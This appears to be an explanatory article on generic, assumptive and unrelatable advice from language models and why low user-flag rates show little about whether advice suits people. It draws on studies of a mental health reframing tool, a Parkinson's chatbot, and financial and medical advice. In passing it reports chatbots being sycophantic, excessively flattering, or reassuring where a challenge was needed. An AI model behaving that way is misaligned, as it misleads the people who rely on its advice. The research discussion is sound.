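# Generic, Assumptive and Unrelatable Advice from Language Models, and What Flag Rates Show About Safety

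## What counts as generic, assumptive or unrelatable advice

Many people now ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for advice about their own lives. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic, which makes Claude, sampled about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each from a different user. Roughly 6% of these users asked what to do in their personal lives. Health made up 27% of these requests, and work and careers 26%.

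Advice is generic if it would suit anyone who asks, assumptive if it rests on a wrong guess about the reader, and unrelatable if it describes a life the reader does not recognise. Such advice often fails without containing anything shocking. Developers and researchers often let people flag bad replies, and some cite the small share flagged as evidence of safety. How good that evidence is depends partly on what kinds of faults the replies have.

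Suppose a person asks a chatbot, "I have been offered a job in another city. Should I take it?" *The Severance Problem* (Litvak and Liu, 2026) starts from almost the same question and lists circumstances that may lie behind it. The person's partner may have just lost a job, a child may be struggling with a coming change of school, and accepting may mean selling the family home. Suppose all of this is true here, but the person has mentioned none of it.

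Generic advice is advice that would be much the same for most people who asked a similar question. For example, a model might tell someone who asks about relocating for a job, "Moving for work is a big decision. Write down the pros and cons, compare the salary with the cost of living, and talk it over with people you trust." This reply is generic even though nothing in it is false. The fault is hard to detect from a single reply because it shows up only in comparison with the replies other people got.

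A second reply reads, "Take it. This is the time to move, while nothing ties you down, and you can always come back if it doesn't work out." This reply gives a definite answer and sounds more personal, but it is also assumptive advice because it depends on something the reader never said and that may be false. Here the reader has a family and may have no house to come back to. The same words would suit a single graduate with a rented room quite well, but only by luck, since the model had no more information about the graduate than about the parent.

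A third reply is "What a beautiful threshold to stand on. Picture yourself waking up in each city, notice what your body tells you, and honour whatever arises." Its suggestion to imagine both lives in some detail before choosing is sensible enough, but a parent working out how to pay a mortgage on one salary may still feel that the reply is meant for somebody else. Unrelatable advice is advice the reader does not recognise as fitting their life, feelings or way of speaking, even if it is correct. Other people can guess that advice has this fault, but they need the reader to confirm it.

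### Telling the faults apart

The third reply is both generic and unrelatable, and such overlaps are common. But a reply can have one fault without the others, which is easier to see when the person gives more detail. Suppose they add that the new job pays 15% more, their partner lost a job in March, and their daughter starts secondary school in the autumn.

A model could answer: "With the raise you'll manage on one income until your partner finds work, which won't take long there." This is specific to the family because it uses details from the person's message, but it is also assumptive, because the person hasn't said what the family spends or what the partner does for a living. Or the model could answer: "Household income is down by one salary and the offer recovers part of it. The dependant changes school in the autumn regardless. Recommendation: accept, and relocate before term." Every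 fact there is accurate and comes from the message, but someone who wrote "my daughter" may find it hard to relate to advice about "the dependant". Advice can also be relatable but generic. "That's a lot to deal with at once, and there may be no perfect answer" could comfort this parent, but it would comfort nearly anyone else too.

Users draw similar distinctions without relying on theory. *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025) collected comments from people who had tried a chatbot that screens for depression. They mentioned shallow responses 36 times and, as a separate complaint, robotic delivery 16 times. People were bothered when the chatbot responded to intense emotional disclosures by reminding them, accurately, that it was not a licensed psychologist.

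A reply can mention the user's daughter and mortgage and still be generic, because it takes the same reassuring approach as most other replies. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) compared replies from three leading models of late 2025 with replies that Reddit users had favoured, across 1,280 situations. Another model sorted the replies by approach and put 91.3% to 99.8% of the models' replies in a single reassuring category, compared with 46.2% of the human replies. The comparison does not show which advice was better, because a popular human reply is not necessarily a good one.

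Some sentences are hard to assign to one fault. "You must be terrified of starting over" is assumptive because it is a guess about the reader, but it is also unrelatable to a reader who feels no terror. The instructions to a model in *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalisation over time, rule out "projecting emotions onto the user", presumably for this reason. They also distinguish using a fact from reciting it. If a user with a master's degree in art history wants ideas for a day trip, the model can suggest towns with good galleries without mentioning the degree.

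### Borderline cases

Health educators had terms for part of this well before chatbots. A 2010 review, *Preventing the Obesity Epidemic by Second Generation Tailored Health Communication*, separates targeted messages, which are meant for a group of people who share some characteristic, from tailored ones, which are meant for an individual. *Optimizing the technological and informational relationship of the health care process*, from 2011, quotes a stricter definition, in which a tailored message is based on characteristics unique to one person and "derived from an individual assessment". Genericness is best treated as a matter of degree, because targeted advice, such as advice for "parents thinking of relocating", is less generic than a list of pros and cons but could still miss everything that matters about the parent who asked.

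The stricter definition also explains why the one-line job question is so awkward. It contains no assessment, and a model with no other information cannot tailor a reply to it. What the model can do is ask a clarifying question, that is, a question meant to learn something about the reader before advising. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, has a small example of this. A user wants help with a Valentine's card for her or his husband. The approved reply asks about tone and shared memories, and the document classes a ready-made card as a violation because a "completely generic card would not really advance the conversation". (That is the version of October 2025; OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list a later revision, from August 2026.)

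General answers are often right, though. If someone asks what a balance sheet shows, the answer is the same for a new parent and a retired banker. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) lists that question among its failure cases, and calls it "Advice Inflation" when a reply turns a neutral question into a personal action plan. One reply in its collection explains liquidity, how easily a person can turn assets into cash, under the words "Why This Matters For Your Inheritance". The personal detail makes the answer longer but no more correct.

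The useful test is whether different facts about the person would change the right answer. They would not change the answer to a question about a balance sheet, but they might greatly change the answer to "I want to start training for a marathon", one of the test questions that Litvak and Liu wrote. They listed facts that would improve an answer, such as baseline fitness and the time available for training, and a smaller set that could reverse it, such as a heart condition or ongoing pain. A standard training plan is fine for many of the people who ask but dangerous for a few, so a generic reply can be unsafe even when nothing in its wording looks unsafe.

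*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) argues that when a question is ambiguous, a single best-guess answer forces the model into "hidden assumptions" about what the user means. A model can also make the same guess openly. When a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, OpenAI prefers a reply that names colleges in Rochester, New York, and invites the user to say if they meant a different Rochester. It counts stopping to ask which city as a violation. But when a user asks "Who's on the roster of the giants?", OpenAI counts a bare list of San Francisco's baseball players as a violation, unless stored information shows that the user follows that team. A hidden assumption can be as small as calling a patient's nurse "her" when the patient has said only "my nurse".

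The principle behind these rulings is to weigh the harm of a wrong guess against the nuisance of a question. Guessing the wrong Rochester wastes a few seconds of the user's time. A wrong guess about who depends on the user's salary could do much more harm, which favours asking, or at least giving a conditional answer such as "If nobody else relies on your income, I'd lean towards taking it. If someone does, tell me more first." That answer is not assumptive because it covers both possibilities. "I'm assuming you live alone, so take it" does depend on a guess, but the user can see the guess and correct it. If the assumption were left unstated, the user would have to work out where the advice went wrong.

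### What a model has to go on

A language model is trained on a very large amount of writing to predict how a text continues. When someone uses it, it works from the text it is given: the user's message, the conversation so far, the developer's instructions, and in some products search results or saved notes about the user. It has no other information about the person. If the partner's lost job isn't mentioned in that text, the model can ask about it, guess, or give advice that doesn't depend on it.

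Developers then adjust the model by preference training, which moves it towards replies that human or model raters prefer. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) describes the common form, in which the model generates several outputs, raters vote for the one they prefer according to set criteria, and the votes guide further training. A vote alone does not show which feature of the reply the rater preferred. Developers can also use clicks from ordinary users in this training. In 2025 OpenAI reported that an update had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and that a training signal based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had contributed.

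### Flags, and the inference from them

A flag marks an output as unacceptable under some instruction, which may be several pages of criteria or a couple of words on a button. *Facilitating Self-Guided Mental Health Interventions Through Human-Language Model Interaction* (Sharma, Rushton and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that suggests reframes, which are more balanced thoughts to replace negative ones. Each suggestion had a button labelled "Flag inappropriate", and users decided for themselves what that label covered.

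A user, a clinician or other expert, or an autograder (a language model that scores or flags a model's outputs) may flag a response. Anthropic used an autograder to look for sycophancy, or excessive agreement and praise, and found some in 9% of the conversations where people wanted guidance, though it warns that its graders may misclassify conversations. Users may not know that a training plan is risky for someone with their symptoms, while experts know the risk but usually know little about the user. Without that context, an expert cannot tell that a statement such as "nothing ties you down" is false. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) compares context-blind evaluators, who see only a question and the replies, with context-aware evaluators, who also see follow-up questions and answers about what the asker needs.

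Flagging also differs from rating every output. If a judge must give a verdict on each reply, as Anthropic's autograder did for sycophancy, a reply without a bad mark has been checked and passed. Where flags are voluntary, the reader may have liked an unmarked reply, disliked it without saying so, or never finished it. Most replies go unmarked. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a chat tool for programmers, users clicked a thumb on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports on a website that writes comments on research papers. Readers voted on 690 of 27,587 comments and disliked 283, which is 1.0% of the comments shown and 41% of those with a vote. Neither figure is the share of comments that were bad.

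Frik and colleagues inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found no feedback tool in 8. They also tested designs on 13 eBay buyers and sellers. When asked to report a serious harm, some participants first looked for a reporting menu or customer support instead of using the thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons. When the researchers added a flag beside the thumbs, some participants could not tell how it differed from thumbs-down. The sample is too small to show much about how common this confusion is, but the two icons clearly need some explanation.

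People infer from a low flag rate that advice was safe and that it suited the people who got it, but the rate is better evidence of safety than of suitability. The readers are the people the advice was for, and anyone whom a reply insults or frightens has a reason to flag it. Sharma and colleagues drew a conclusion about safety. Readers flagged 0.65% of the suggestions, and the researchers wrote that their analysis of the flagged content "suggests that these efforts were largely successful", meaning their work to prevent harm. They did not offer the low figure as proof that the suggestions suited their readers. For flags to show that, readers would have to notice that advice was generic, assumptive or unrelatable and also think of that as something to flag. The parent with the job offer would have little reason to press "Flag inappropriate" under any of the three replies.

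## A field study in which readers flagged 0.65% of suggestions

The "Flag inappropriate" button was part of a tool that Sharma and colleagues put on the website of Mental Health America, a US charity whose staff helped run the study. The participants were visitors who chose to use the tool and gave consent. They were unpaid, and some were as young as 13. The tool ran on GPT-3, a model that OpenAI introduced in 2020 and has long since replaced, so the technology is out of date. The study is still useful because the researchers published a count of flags alongside participants' ratings of how the exercise went.

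The exercise was cognitive restructuring, a technique from cognitive behavioural therapy in which a person notices a distorted negative thought and works out a more balanced one. Common distortions are called thinking traps. Someone who hears that the boss wants a quick word and concludes "I'm going to get fired!" is catastrophising, or assuming the worst. Most self-guided versions are paper worksheets moved online, and people often find them difficult or upsetting to complete alone. Mental Health America's *Do-it-yourself tools* page says AI was added because young people in particular had struggled to come up with reframes without support.

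### The five steps and the filters

Sharma and colleagues illustrate the process with a PhD student. The student writes down the thought ("I'll never complete my PhD") and describes a recent situation behind it, such as a failed research project. The student then names the emotion and rates its strength from 1 to 10. In the fourth step, GPT-3 ranks 13 thinking traps by how likely each is to apply, and the student selects those that seem right. The student's choice matters because the model's top choice was correct only about 63% of the time in testing.

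In the fifth step, the reframe, the software searched a collection of thoughts and reframes from mental health experts, picked the five cases most similar to the student's, and gave them to GPT-3 as examples to follow. The student then saw three suggestions. One was roughly that the student was disappointed about the project but could still finish by working hard and not giving up. This is somewhat generic, because it would suit a great many students with a failed project. It is also somewhat assumptive, because it takes for granted that hard work is all that's needed, when the student has said nothing about funding or a supervisor. Few people would call it inappropriate, though.

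The student could pick a suggestion, edit it, or ignore all three and write something else. The student could also ask for more suggestions, including ones meant to be more relatable to the situation, set out next steps, or offer more support.

Every suggestion had to pass two automatic filters before anyone saw it. The first, from Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, removed content that it classed as hate, sexual content, violence or self-harm. The second, which the researchers added, discarded any suggestion that matched one of 50 text patterns. These patterns were based on word lists for assessing suicide risk and caught phrases such as "want to die" and "harm myself". Before launch, the team also tried the tool in a closed test, looked for inputs that might produce harmful outputs, and adjusted the filters accordingly.

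No human monitored the conversations as they happened. Mental Health America tells users this on the tool's page and gives them crisis numbers to call or text. The consent form also warned that some of the generated content might be upsetting. The flag button let users report content that got past the filters.

### What people flagged

People flagged 301 of 46,593 suggestions, or 0.65%. Sharma and colleagues read the flagged suggestions and found that in a few dozen, GPT-3 had repeated the person's negative description of themselves. For example, someone who wrote "I'm a failure" received the suggestion "I may be a 'failure', but I'm still trying my best." The researchers worried that such wording could reinforce the belief the exercise was supposed to weaken.

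The model kept the wrong part of the message, a fault that doesn't fit any of the three kinds of poor advice. The suggestion uses the person's own word, so it is neither generic nor assumptive. The researchers point out that repeating parts of someone's thought or situation usually helps, because it acknowledges what the person is going through and makes the reframe more personal. A rule against echoing the user would therefore have removed some of the best suggestions along with the worst.

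A few dozen is a small part of 301, and Sharma and colleagues don't describe what was wrong with the rest. Some may have been bland or based on a bad guess, and some people may have pressed the button by accident. The researchers do report that many people who flagged a suggestion chose another of the three on screen and later reported good results. So a flag in this study often marked a suggestion the person had rejected, and it doesn't necessarily mean the session went badly.

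None of the 301 flagged suggestions mentioned suicide or self-harm. Sharma and colleagues took this as a sign that their safety mechanisms "were likely effective". It is some evidence for that, since readers would likely flag a suggestion telling a distressed person to harm themselves. But the filters had already removed the suggestions with the most recognisable phrases, and the review did not cover the 46,292 suggestions that nobody had flagged. It also concerned only one kind of harm. A suggestion that someone in an abusive relationship should be more patient contains no phrase about self-harm, and the person reading it might agree with it rather than flag it.

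### Which suggestions the total includes

The total of 46,593 suggestions is exactly three times 15,531, the number of people who completed the survey at the end, and each person saw three suggestions by default. Sharma and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at the total, but they seem to have either counted three suggestions for each person who finished or multiplied. A direct count of everything on people's screens would be very unlikely to give an exact multiple.

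If the inference is right, the total leaves out any extra suggestions that people requested. There were probably many of these, since 38.6% of the people who were given the option to ask for more relatable, practical or supportive suggestions in a trial used it.

The total would also leave out any suggestions people saw before quitting. Of the 43,347 people who consented, 27,816 (64.17%) dropped out before completing the survey. This is not unusual, as the researchers cite dropout rates of 70% to 99.5% for online self-help tools. Many of those who dropped out may have left before the fifth step and seen no suggestions. But at least some saw suggestions, because the researchers report a nonzero dropout rate for people who flagged something.

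The dropout rate was 38.2% among people who flagged a suggestion and 46.5% among people who flagged nothing. The overall rate has to lie between the rates for these two groups, but it was reported as 64.17%, so the comparison must have used a different group of people or a different definition of dropping out. It may have covered only people who reached the suggestions, since nobody else had anything to flag.

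Suppose that is what happened, and a little under half of the people who saw suggestions left before finishing. The 15,531 who finished would then be part of a group of about 29,000, who would have seen about 87,000 default suggestions. If the 301 flags include those from people who left, the flag rate would be about 0.35%. If the 301 flags came only from people who finished, 0.65% is roughly right for that group, and any flags from people who left are missing from the count. The first possibility would make the published rate too high, so there is no reason to think the researchers chose their total to flatter the tool. The more serious gap is that people who found the suggestions useless or upsetting could close the page without flagging anything, and the flag rate would not include their reaction.

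Sharma and colleagues found no significant difference in dropout between flaggers and others, which is slightly surprising given the gap of eight percentage points. If 301 different people had each flagged one suggestion, the gap would probably have been significant, so a smaller number of people may have flagged several suggestions each.

### How people rated the result

The survey results are more mixed than the flag rate. The researchers ran several experiments at once, and their main outcome figures come from 1,922 of the people who finished.

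| Outcome | Share of 1,922 people |
|---|---|
| Found their reframe relatable | 80.49% |
| Found it memorable | 70.49% |
| Found it helpful | 65.65% |
| Negative emotion became weaker | 67.64% |
| Negative emotion did not change | 24.56% |
| Negative emotion became stronger | 7.80% |

About 660 people did not find that the reframe helped with the thought they were struggling with, and 150 felt worse than when they started. Most of those 150 had moved by a single point on the ten-point scale, which could be little more than noise in how people rate their feelings. Even if every flag came from a different person, at most 301 people pressed the button, about 2% of those who finished. Most of the people the exercise did not help therefore flagged nothing.

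The ratings concern the reframe each person ended up with, which might be one of GPT-3's suggestions word for word, an edited version, or something the person wrote from scratch, so the 34% who weren't helped should not be read as the share of bad suggestions. Someone who ignored two poor suggestions and used a good one would give a high rating and might flag nothing, and then the two poor ones would not show up in either measure. A sound suggestion can also fail to help because the problem is too big for a five-minute exercise. People whose thoughts were about hopelessness gave their reframes an average of 2.66 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 3.19 across all topics.

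The survey also measured "relatable" narrowly, by asking people how strongly they agreed that they believed in the reframe they had come up with. A person can believe that one failed project doesn't end a PhD and still find the sentence generic.

The clearest evidence of generic and unrelatable suggestions came from an optional question about what people liked and disliked. Some wrote that the suggestions for complex problems were "superficial", "artificial" or "hard to relate to". Sharma and colleagues give no count of these comments, so they can't be turned into a rate. But they do show that some people noticed these faults and were willing to mention them when they had a box to write in. (The researchers also ran trials on what the tool asked people and how simply it phrased its suggestions, which bear on why readers fail to relate to advice.)

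### What happened to the tool afterwards

Mental Health America still lists the tool under the name "Changing Thoughts with an AI assistant". Tim Althoff, who helped write the field study, has since co-written *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (Arnaout, Goel and colleagues, 2026), a critique of how researchers evaluate such tools.

Arnaout and colleagues reviewed 135 papers on language technology for mental health and found that half relied only on standard automatic scores, while more than half involved no human evaluation. They want researchers who build these tools to ask whether people's symptoms and daily lives improve, whether different groups find the tool acceptable, and whether new risks emerge. A flag rate provides a little evidence about risks, but it can't show whether anyone got better.

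The field study's flag figures appear again in a doctoral dissertation, *Human-AI Collaboration to Support Mental Health and Well-Being* (Sharma, 2024), among the results of a later eight-week trial. They are almost certainly the original result, not a second measurement, because the counts are identical (301 of 46,593).

The eight-week trial is valuable because it had comparison groups. The field study's headline figures compare people's feelings before and after the exercise, and some people might have felt better after writing about their problem without AI. Sharma randomly assigned people to the tool with AI suggestions, the same tool without them, or reading material alone. On first use, people with AI rated their reframes as slightly more effective, by 0.18 standard deviations, but their emotions improved by about as much as those of people using the tool without AI. Over the eight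 weeks, the AI group practised more often, but depression, anxiety and skill at restructuring changed by similar amounts in both groups.

People aged 18 to 24 did better with the AI suggestions, but people who began with severe anxiety did somewhat worse with them on several measures, including how effective they found their reframes. The study made many such comparisons, so one or two of the differences may be due to chance. If the effect on anxious people is real, flags could hardly have revealed it, because none of those people knew how they would have done with the other version.

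### Later deployments with user feedback

Other teams have since reported on advice tools in public use or in trials, though few give a figure comparable to the 0.65%. The closest comes from a chatbot that a German foundation offers to people with Parkinson's disease. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* (Lange, Mardi and colleagues, 2026) examined all 2,035 conversations from the chatbot's first 129 days. Users left feedback on 267 of them, and the feedback was negative or mixed in 28, or 1.4% of all conversations. Two long conversations accounted for 12 of the 38 negative ratings.

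In addition to relying on users, the researchers had a separate model grade every conversation, and it picked out 212 for human review. Neurologists confirmed critical problems in five of the conversations that the model or the users had identified. In one, the chatbot had given wrong information about a clinical trial, and the user had complained. In another, a person expressed suicidal thoughts soon after being diagnosed, and the chatbot offered no crisis contacts.

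Lange and colleagues also had neurologists read a random sample of 100 conversations that the model had graded as good, a check missing from the Mental Health America study. Four of the conversations contained critical errors. In one, the chatbot had identified a common Parkinson's medicine as a different drug. A patient would have trouble spotting that error, since they may have been asking what the medicine was.

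A team can also review all the output itself instead of relying on user flags. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (2025) describes a trial of Woebot, a mental health chatbot, in which researchers reviewed all the generated text afterwards and found no failures of the technical guardrails they had defined beforehand. This method can find problems that users never flag, but only those that break a predefined rule, and a bland reply might well break none.

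A chatbot can have a clean safety record and still give impersonal advice. In the pilot study *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (2026), 8% of participants triggered an automatic safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and found that nobody needed to be contacted under the study's criteria. Participants described the chatbot as emotionally validating but said its personalisation and depth of conversation were limited.

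Nobody appears to have published user flags from a deployment sorted into generic, assumptive and unrelatable advice. The Parkinson's study comes closest to counting one of these faults, though it used a grading model instead of flags. The model found gaps in the chatbot's knowledge in 12.3% of conversations, often because a user wanted a local support group or specialist clinic and the chatbot had no details. Lange and colleagues judged that these gaps rarely made the answers unsafe but did make them less useful locally.

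Sorting flags by reason would not be difficult. For reports of harm, Frik and colleagues recommend a list of preset reasons, such as offensive, biased or unexpectedly sexual content, with a large text box for anything else. A developer could add "this could be for anyone" or "this is wrong about me" to such a list. People do seem to report problems when asked. In *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* (2026), young people and health professionals assessed answers to mental health questions, some written by ChatGPT and some by professionals. When invited to report problems, 49% of the young people and 84% of the professionals named at least one. These figures can't be compared directly with 0.65%, because they are shares of people rather than answers and include complaints about the human answers. But these participants had been asked to look for faults, whereas visitors to Mental Health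 America's site had come for help with a painful thought.

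## How generic advice arises

Generic advice has two main causes. People often leave out the facts a model would need to tailor its answer to them, and training pushes models towards replies that few people object to. Both can affect the same conversation, but including more detail in messages would help only with the first.

### What people leave out

In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked about 1,000 American adults to write to a chatbot for financial advice. Each person described their finances and asked how much to spend over the coming year and how to invest. The researchers told them to assume that the chatbot knew nothing about them, but the average description was only 43 words long, and only 34% of people gave any dollar amount.

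One 23-year-old earning about $30,000 mentioned spending little beyond food and gas, and wanted a fairly safe way to start investing. The researchers changed the age and income slightly and sent the request to GPT-5.2, which was OpenAI's newest model when they ran the study. It recommended building an emergency fund, paying off expensive debt, saving 15–30% of income and buying a low-cost index fund. The message hadn't mentioned rent or a workplace pension, so the reply covered these with "if" clauses. This is decent advice, but it would suit almost any young worker on a low wage. (The researchers had also capped replies at 200 words, which left little room for detail.)

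About 83% of the replies discussed keeping some money within easy reach, usually in an emergency fund, though only 6% of people had brought this up. Rules of thumb were also common. When the researchers converted the advice into exact figures, 30.7% of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%. The replies probably relied on rules of thumb more than this figure suggests, because the conversion replaced each range with its midpoint. Advice to save 15–30%, for example, became 22.5%, which looks more like a calculated figure than a rule of thumb.

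The researchers then wrote a fuller prompt that included the person's age, income, account balances and employment, and the share of round-number saving rates fell to 14.6%. This prompt also included tax rules, expected investment returns and an instruction to act as a professional adviser, so the extra personal facts may not account for the whole drop.

People who know little about money may not know which facts an adviser needs. In *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice*, a Stanford article about a study by Choukhmane and colleagues, Blumberg (2026) reports that participants with low financial literacy put less information in their prompts and got less personalised advice. To estimate what this might cost them, the researchers simulated people who followed the chatbot's advice every year from age 22. With prompts from the low-literacy group, the simulated savers had $45,878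 less at age 60, or about 4% less than the others. They saved about as much but put less of it in stocks.

The dollar figure is imprecise, with a standard error of $26,282, and missing facts may not explain all of it. People with high financial literacy used more investment terms in their prompts and got replies that also contained more of them, so the model may have been responding partly to their vocabulary.

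Leaving things out can do more damage in medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues) describes a study in which 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios and said what might be wrong and what the patient should do. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which are all old models now. The rest used whatever they normally would at home, such as a web search. When given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the other group.

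The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the person gave only part of the information needed in the opening message, despite having received a full description of the case. In 7 of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later.

Missing facts explain less than half of the drop, though. During the conversations, the models named a relevant condition about 69% of the time, roughly 26 percentage points lower than when they saw the full scenario. More was lost afterwards, when people left the models' correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one reply recommended lying down in a dark room and the other emergency care. The first reply would suit most people with a headache, but a real patient who followed it might have died.

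*Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which users named one-size-fits-all responses as a main shortcoming of mental health chatbots. Some users put considerable effort into rewriting their prompts until ChatGPT gave them a reply that suited them.

### Why votes favour a reply that few people dislike

In preference training, developers often use raters' votes to train a second model to predict which reply would win, then adjust the chatbot towards replies that this model scores highly. Raters differ in ways the votes don't record, such as whether they have children. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls this missing information "hidden context". It proves that standard methods combine the votes according to the Borda count, a voting rule in which an option earns one point for every option a voter ranks below it.

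A made-up example shows how this can favour generic advice. Suppose 90 raters see four answers to the one-line question about a job in another city. Thirty of the raters are single, 30 are parents, and 30 look after an elderly relative. Three of the answers each suit one of these groups, and the fourth is a list of pros and cons. Everyone ranks the answer for their own situation first and the list second, and they split evenly over which of the other two should come last.

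The list gets 2 points from each of the 90 raters, for a total of 180. Each tailored answer gets 3 points from the 30 people it suits and an average of half a point from the other 60, for a total of 120. The list wins even though nobody thinks it is the best answer. It also gets two-thirds of the votes against any one tailored answer.

The outcome depends on who the raters are. If 60 of the 90 were single, 15 were parents and 15 were carers, the answer for single people would get 195 points and beat the list. A model trained on those votes would tend to tell everyone to take the job, which is assumptive advice for the parents and carers. So the same voting rule can produce generic advice when raters are divided and assumptive advice when most of them are alike. The problem shrinks if the question describes the person's circumstances, because raters can then judge the replies against those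 instead of their own.

Raters also tend to prefer familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes earlier findings that raters favour replies to which a base model, one trained only to predict text, assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Collecting more votes doesn't solve this, because the extra votes reflect the same preference. But training doesn't always reduce variety. In the paper's own experiments, models trained on example texts sometimes varied more than the texts they were supposed to match.

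*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research in which training on example replies preserved variety and preference training then reduced it. By the end, models gave only answers with the same meaning to 40–79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA test. This is weak evidence about advice, because the test mostly contains factual questions, which a good model should answer the same way every time.

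### One approach for almost everyone

The comparison with Reddit replies in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* is better evidence because it concerns advice itself. In that paper, Kumar and colleagues had a model sort the replies into five approaches, which they call personas. A Healer reassures and a Stoic challenges, and both help the person think the decision through. An Enabler is a failed Healer, who comforts people without helping them face the problem. A Doomer is a failed Stoic, who is harsh and offers no way forward. A Technician gives neutral, practical help.

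| Approach | Human replies | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healer | 46.2% | 99.8% | 95.5% | 91.3% |
| Stoic | 7.6% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Technician | 5.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Enabler | 20.2% | 0.2% | 3.1% | 4.2% |
| Doomer | 20.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Effective number of personas | 3.87 | 1.01 | 1.24 | 1.45 |

The last row condenses each column into one number. The effective number of personas is the number of equally common approaches that would give the same amount of variety. It is the exponential of the entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of shares is:

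N = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is the share of replies that take each approach. If a model used each of two approaches for half its replies, the entropy would be 0.693 and N would be 2. If it used one approach for 90% of replies and another for 10%, the entropy would be 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325, and N would be 1.38. An approach that a model rarely uses therefore adds little to N. Gemini 3 Pro used four approaches, but its N was about 1.5.

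People changed their approach to suit the situation. Some of the posts came from a forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. When the community had decided the poster was in the wrong, 93% of the human replies were something other than Healer. For GPT-5.1, the share of replies other than Healer was at most 1.1% in each of the 14 kinds of situation.

The models received the same posts as the human advisers, so a lack of detail in the posts doesn't explain this well. Kumar and colleagues also found signs that a model's internal state can contain information about which approach is needed even when its reply doesn't take that approach. They trained a simple classifier on the internal state of a small open model, Olmo-3-7B, recorded just before it replied. The classifier identified 75% of the situations that called for a constructive challenge, but Olmo's replies provided one in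 only 5% of those situations. This doesn't prove that Olmo uses the information. A classifier given only simple features of the text did almost as well overall, so the right approach may often be fairly obvious from the post.

The size of the gap between people and models depends on which model sorts the replies. Gemma-4-31B put 55.4–78.8% of the models' replies in the Healer category, compared with 13.8% of the human ones. Qwen3.5-27B, sorting the same replies, put 65.4–92.0% of the models' replies there, compared with 14.5% of the human ones. The gap is large in each case, but only the original judge put nearly every model reply in that category. The categories also describe only a reply's approach, so a model could in principle reassure 1,280 people and still give each a different plan.

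Olmo's developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training, and comparing the copies shows when the reassuring style appears. The Healer share was 26.9% after Olmo had learned to predict text, 70.2% after it had trained on example replies, 78.2% after preference training, and 74.0% in the finished model. Most of the rise came before preference training, so votes on Olmo's replies can't be the only cause, and the example replies probably matter too. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* mentions a similar case in which researchers traced a recurring "Elias/lighthouse" pattern in one open model's fiction to 3,053 stories in its later training data.

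The first copy of Olmo needed a different prompt format from the others, which may account for part of the jump. The Healer share rose under all three judges, but with Qwen as judge, the rise was slightly larger in the preference stage than in the stage before it. The effective number of personas fell from 3.73 to 2.33 under the original judge but rose under the other two, which had classed most of the earliest replies as Enabler. It is fairly safe to conclude that training made Olmo more reassuring, but less clear that it made Olmo's approach less varied.

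### Why copying human advice made replies worse

One way to make models less uniform is to train them on advice from people. Kumar and colleagues tried this with three versions of Olmo. One learned from the human replies alone, and the other two also learned a short plan or a line of reasoning that led up to each reply. The models' replies became more varied, with the effective number of personas rising from 2.33 to between 4.08 and 4.40, compared with 4.08 for the human replies to the same situations.

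But many of the new replies were bad. In 199 situations where the human adviser had challenged the person constructively, the imitation models' replies were Doomer 57–68% of the time. The researchers then asked 178 people with experience of giving advice to rank replies without knowing where they came from. These raters placed each imitation model above ordinary Olmo only about a quarter of the time, both for what the person would want to hear now and for what would help in the longer term.

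Part of the problem may be the advice Olmo copied. About half of it came from Reddit, where people vote for confident or entertaining comments as well as wise ones, and the judge had classed about 40% of the human replies as Enabler or Doomer. The training also seems to have damaged Olmo's general abilities. The version trained on human replies alone lost 18 percentage points on school maths problems, so raters may have been rejecting a less capable model as well as a harsher one. The experiment can't show how much of the raters' verdict came from the wording, the tone or the content.

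A two-stage method worked better because it kept the human's approach without copying the human's words. In the first stage, Olmo wrote six replies to each situation, three of them with guidance drawn from the human reply. The researchers trained Olmo on whichever reply came closest to the human's approach. In the second stage, Olmo wrote new replies, and another model scored them for qualities such as tone, honesty and understanding of the situation. After both stages, Olmo challenged people in 51.0% of the cases where a judge thought this was warranted, compared with 28.6% after training on the quality scores alone. It also challenged people in 6.4% of the cases where a judge thought no challenge was needed, about half the rate of the imitation models.

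A second group of 159 raters ranked this version above ordinary Olmo 56.3% of the time for longer-term help, but only 49.5% of the time for immediate preference. A developer who collected only immediate votes would have had no reason to choose it. Raters also saw slightly more potential for harm in the new version, by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, although the model judges had predicted less. The raters were predicting how the advice would affect other people, and neither study checked what happened to anyone who followed it.

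### Measuring how generic a reply is

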